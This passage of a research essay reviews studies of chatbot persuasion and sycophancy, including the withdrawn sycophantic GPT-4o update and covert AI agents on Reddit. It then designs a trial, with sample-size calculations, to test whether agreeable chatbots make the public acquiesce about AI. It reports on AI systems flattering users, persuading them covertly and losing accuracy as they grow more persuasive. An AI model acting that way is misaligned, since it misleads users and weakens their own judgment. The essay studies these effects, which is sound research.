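Chatbots are good at persuading people when told to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. Models whose only instruction was to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. Telling them to use facts and evidence raised that to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that increased persuasiveness most also made the models less accurate.

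By June 2026 the best models were more persuasive than elite human debaters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with 56 such debaters, including four world champions, who had three weeks' notice, paid research time and a chance to win £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters against the AI did not close the gap, but limiting the AI to human message length and speed did. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted ones. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

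Campaign advertisements also persuade less than chatbots. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested both on whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Conversations with AI raised support for this by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

A chatbot that used these abilities to argue that AI is in good hands might well produce an acquiescent public, but by persuasion. Researchers can distinguish persuasion from reinforcement by studying contented and worried people separately. Arguments in favour of AI should weaken worried people's views and strengthen contented people's, whereas a chatbot that simply agrees with users should strengthen both groups' views.

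Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such large effects outside studies. An experiment published eight days later, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), suggests why. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

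Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The three researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't make users sit through an argument.

This result is reassuring about persuasion, but it doesn't measure the effect of prolonged agreement. The covert chatbot opposed its users' views, while the payroll clerk's chatbot agrees with hers. People might dismiss occasional objections but still welcome occasional agreement. The people who used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks were in much the same position as the clerk, but they served as the baseline. Testing whether the chatbot kept their views in place would have required another group that used a neutral chatbot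 or none.

Another experiment did test agreement, though only briefly. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that GPT-4 talked with 1,968 people under instructions to strengthen their political views, weaken them, or discuss something else. Attempts to weaken a view lowered people's confidence in it for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen one had no detectable effect. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, likewise found that people's own positions were about the same whether a chatbot had agreed or disagreed with them.

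These results count against the third premise and fit poorly with the gains in certainty that Rathje and colleagues found. Perhaps many participants were already almost as certain as they could be. If it is easier to make people less certain of their views than more certain, reinforcement would consist mostly of protecting them from doubts. A trial could then detect reinforcement only by exposing people to something that might make them doubt.

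### Opinions and actions

Even an accurate measure of opinion could miss acquiescence, because a conversation can change what people do without changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, including one against facial recognition. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

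The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the chatbot changed people's opinions and how much it increased petition signing. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

That second pattern is a problem for the claim about acquiescence. The clerk's colleague, who suspects that the overtime system short-changes part-timers, is like those supporters, so a chatbot could apparently have got her to act. But the chatbots in these experiments had instructions to collect signatures. An agreeable chatbot without such instructions might never mention the consultation form.

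*What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) comes closer to the mechanism the claim depends on. The researchers randomly gave some of about 4,000 Americans information about past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant, or both. The assistant generally recommended cutting back, and its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their spending. But it left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of it largely unchanged. Household budgeting is very different from politics, but a chatbot that can change what people do about rising prices might also change what they do about their worries over AI.

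### Resignation and lack of means

The clerk's neighbour thinks complaining is useless, and he might keep quiet whichever chatbot he used, or without one. In a randomized trial, people like him would be equally quiet in every group, so nobody would mistake their resignation for an effect of the chatbot. But they could hide a real effect. If participants have no way to object, or no hope that objecting will work, then nobody objects in any group, and the trial can't show whether a chatbot's agreement makes people less likely to object.

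A trial has to give people a way to object and vary how likely it seems to work. Researchers could give a random half of each chatbot group a two-minute objection form and a true account of a complaint that got a system changed. If objections rose by the same large amount in every group, people had been quiet because they lacked a way to object or hope that it would work, and the chatbots had little effect. If objections rose less among people with an agreeable chatbot, the chatbot's agreement would be the more likely reason for their silence.

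### The missing experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues have come closest to running the trial needed to test the claim. Their three-week study had groups that used sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbots, and a group that had no AI conversations. But the participants discussed their personal lives, and no group used a chatbot as its maker released it.

A better trial would last about six months and compare four groups, or arms:

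- no chatbot
- a neutral chatbot, which sets out the considerations on each side without affirming the user's view
- an ordinary chatbot with its default settings
- the same chatbot with instructions to agree

Comparing the ordinary chatbot with no chatbot would show how today's products affect the public. Comparing it with the neutral chatbot would show what a company could change by making its product less agreeable. If the ordinary chatbot doesn't produce the effect, the sycophantic chatbot would still show whether agreement can produce it at all.

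The researchers would first sort people by their existing views: those who believe AI is in good hands, those who are worried and think objecting works, those who are worried and think it doesn't, and those with no opinion. They would then randomly assign people within each group to the study's arms. Without the sorting, opposite effects on contented and worried people could cancel out in the average.

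The no-chatbot arm would be the hardest to run because many people already use chatbots every day. Researchers could pay them to stop, as Broockman and Kalla paid Fox viewers to watch CNN, but some would cheat. If a quarter of this arm kept using chatbots as usual, the measured difference would shrink by a quarter, and the trial would need almost 80 per cent more people to detect it.

A chatbot can agree with people about AI only when they bring it up, so the researchers could ask half of the participants to discuss a news story about AI with their chatbot every week and give the rest no instructions. The first group would show what frequent agreement does, and the second would show what people encounter in ordinary life.

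#### What to measure

Asking people every month how certain they are is easy, but it can't show whether their views would resist change. The researchers could test this by ending the trial with the same strong case against each person's own view. Chatbots told to persuade can move people by ten points or more, so there should be enough movement for any reduction from reinforcement to show. If months of agreement had strengthened the clerk's view, she should move less than a similar person who had used the neutral chatbot.

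The same test could measure deference. Half of the participants would hear the opposing case from the chatbot they had used for six months, and half from an unfamiliar one. If the familiar chatbot's agreement had only hardened participants' views, both chatbots should have trouble changing them. If it had also led participants to trust that chatbot and defer to it, the familiar chatbot should change their views more than the unfamiliar one.

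Researchers could measure how much people look for other sources by offering them articles from several sides and recording which ones they open and how long they read. They could measure how readily people hand over decisions by giving each person some money to divide among charities and the option to let the chatbot choose.

Real actions would include signing petitions, donating and writing to a representative. The petitions should ask for both more and less regulation of AI, so that people who are just politically active aren't mistaken for objectors to AI. AI can affect such actions. In the fundraising part of Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of AI with human experts, AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a possible pound and professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence, relative to a conversation about something else. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable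 effect on a new decision to donate, so a single conversation might not keep people active or passive for long.

The researchers could also create a small transfer of power. Halfway through, they could announce that an AI system will now decide who gets each month's 20-dollar bonus, and that anyone who prefers a human to decide can send in a short form. Not sending the form would count as acquiescence. The researchers could then compare the arms to see whether agreeable conversations had made people less likely to send it.

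#### Consent

Participants would have to agree to all this in advance. In one field experiment, which its researchers discontinued, covert AI agents argued with Reddit users who didn't know they were taking part, and the backlash was severe. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses the agents' tactics.

But telling people too much could spoil the trial. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk with a persuasive chatbot. Labeling it as AI made no meaningful difference to how much it persuaded people. When the researchers also showed people the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its goal, the persuasive effect fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. A workable compromise would be to tell everyone at the start that the chatbots differ in style, and explain the differences at the end.

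Shortly before the final measurements, the researchers could tell a random half of the participants in the sycophantic arm that their chatbot had been instructed to agree with them. If this made them less certain, they had probably been treating its agreement as evidence, as Batista and Griffiths's model assumes. If they stayed just as certain, they may have adopted the chatbot's arguments as their own reasons, or its agreement may never have mattered to them.

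### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which they call power, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. For an average on a scale, the number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation, and the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 and 80 per cent. Rathje and colleagues' agreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme. If the standard deviation is 25, detecting a shift of that size takes

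n = 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 7.18 ≈ 1,365 people per arm

A standard deviation of 25 is an assumption, but a plausible one for opinions on a 100-point scale. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr treat 3.7 points as 0.15 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation just under 25. Researchers can also reduce the number of participants they need by adjusting for people's initial answers. If initial and final answers correlate at 0.64, as Annenberg found for opinions about AI's impact over a few months, about 800 people per arm would be enough.

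For a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition, the formula uses the two rates, p₁ and p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

If 10 per cent of people act in one arm and 8 per cent in the other, detecting the difference requires about 3,200 people per arm (7.84 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004).

Testing whether agreement affects worried and contented people differently requires a much larger trial. If each group makes up half of every arm, each group's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. The trial therefore needs four times as many people to detect a difference between the groups as large as the overall effect.

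| What the trial should detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| Attitudes shift by 2.68 points (standard deviation 25) | 1,365 |
| Attitudes shift by 0.034 standard deviations | 13,600 |
| The share who act falls from 10% to 8% | 3,200 |
| The share who act falls from 5% to 4% | 6,700 |
| The share who act falls from 5% to 4.8% | 183,000 |
| The shift in attitudes is 2.68 points larger in one group of prior view than in the other | 5,460 |
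| The share who act falls by 2 points more in one group than in the other (rates near 10%) | 12,800 |

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that covert argument produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations. If agreement in everyday use has as small an effect, a trial with 1,365 people per arm would probably miss it.

All these figures are for people who stay to the end. Kim and colleagues got 82 per cent of their participants back after a month. A six-month trial that lost 30 per cent would have to start with about 4,600 people per arm to finish with 3,200. It would still have a problem if more people left some arms than others.

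Small effects on action can matter even when no ordinary trial could detect them. The earlier example with 600 worried people depended on a drop in the action rate from 5 per cent to 4.8. Detecting that drop would take 183,000 people per arm, which a research team can't recruit but a large AI company could.

Assigning chatbots to individuals would also miss how people affect each other, as in the chain of complaints among the drivers at the clerk's firm. Testing this requires giving everyone at a workplace the same kind of chatbot and comparing whole workplaces. People at one workplace tend to resemble each other, so each additional colleague provides less new information. With 20 people per workplace and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people as one that assigns individuals. Detecting the fall from 10 to 8 per cent would therefore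 require more than 300 workplaces in each arm.

### The GPT-4o update and other population evidence

Companies sometimes change a chatbot for all its users at once, which can serve as a natural experiment. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had lost the update by the 29th and paying users were due to lose it later that day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

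Researchers could compare how opinions changed over those days among ChatGPT users and among people who used other chatbots. This would be more informative than comparing heavy users with light ones, because ChatGPT users hadn't chosen the update.

But the update lasted only about four days. If the clerk brings up AI once every three weeks, the chance that she did so during those four days was roughly one in five. Even if every such conversation produced the full shift of 2.68 points, the average shift among people like her would be about half a point. Detecting it would take some 38,000 people in each group, all surveyed that week.

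Reinforcement also needs time to become visible, because most people go four days without meeting anything that would otherwise have changed their minds.

The flattery was also unusually easy to spot, and people who notice flattery may discount it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that many users found the flattery so excessive that they called the model unusable. OpenAI lists validating doubts and fuelling anger among the effects of the update, so the update could also have led some worried users to object more.

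The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 might be more useful because the change lasted. Safety testers rated GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. Researchers could compare paying and non-paying users before and after the release, but these groups differ in other ways, and the users who went back to GPT-4o chose to. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides agreeableness.

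There is plenty of data on how people reacted to the model itself. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) examined Reddit discussions of new releases and found that the reaction to GPT-5 in roughly the first nine days correlated at 0.78 with the results over a longer period. A short window can therefore capture what users think of a chatbot, but finding out whether the chatbot changed their willingness to challenge an employer or a county requires different data.

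The most useful population evidence would come from a company randomly giving a few hundred thousand consenting users a less agreeable version of its chatbot for several months. Outside researchers could then survey these users and count real objections, much as Nyhan and his colleagues worked with Facebook in 2020. Researchers could also follow employers or counties that introduce chatbots at different times and see whether complaints about other automated systems fall after each introduction. That would resemble the research on newspaper openings, but it would measure the effect of having a chatbot at all, not of how agreeable it is.

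Without a comparison of this kind, a quiet public and the absence of visible AI persuasion count neither for reinforcement nor against it.

### Results that would decide each premise

Researchers should write down how they will interpret the results before they run the trial, because expert intuition is a poor guide here. Only 2.4 per cent of the specialists who forecast Conlon and Schwardmann's results correctly predicted the direction of both the ordinary chatbot's effect and the effect of the extra sycophancy.

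Researchers also need to distinguish between failing to find an effect and showing that any effect is small. With 1,365 people per arm and a standard deviation of 25, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about 1.9 points. That result would make an effect of 2.68 points unlikely but would be consistent with an effect of 1 point. "Refute" in the table therefore means that the trial has ruled out any effect large enough to matter, and researchers have to choose that size in advance.

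The first two premises are only claims that something can happen, and for these the table lists results that would refute the versions about chatbots and AI.

| Premise | Would support it | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication that converts few people can hold views in place | More people keep their original view with an agreeable chatbot than with a neutral one or none | Views hold better only when people discuss AI every week at the researchers' request | People keep their views equally often in every arm, even after hearing strong opposing arguments |
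| 2. Views held in place can lead to acquiescence | Where a chatbot keeps contented people contented, fewer of them object to the AI bonus system | Their views hold, but they object as often as people whose views changed | People whose views held object more often, whatever the view |
| 3. Agreeable AI strengthens the views people hold | With an ordinary chatbot, both contented and worried people become surer and harder to argue out of their views | Only the chatbot with instructions to agree has this effect | Even that chatbot leaves people no surer and no harder to move than the neutral one |
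| 4. Enough views are complacent, or the strengthening tilts towards inaction | Total objections fall, either because contented people stay content or because fewer worried people act | Both sides become firmer and total objections stay the same | Total objections rise, because worried people act more |
| 5. Trust in an agreeable AI turns into deference | After months of agreement, people accept new answers from the familiar chatbot more readily than from an unfamiliar one | People say they trust the familiar chatbot more but accept its answers no more often | Months of agreement add nothing to trust or to the acceptance of new answers |
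| Conclusion: acquiescence without conversion | Fewer people object with an ordinary chatbot than with a neutral one or none, and no more of them have changed sides | Objections fall only among people who changed sides, or only where objecting is difficult | People object at least as often with an ordinary chatbot, even when objecting is easy |
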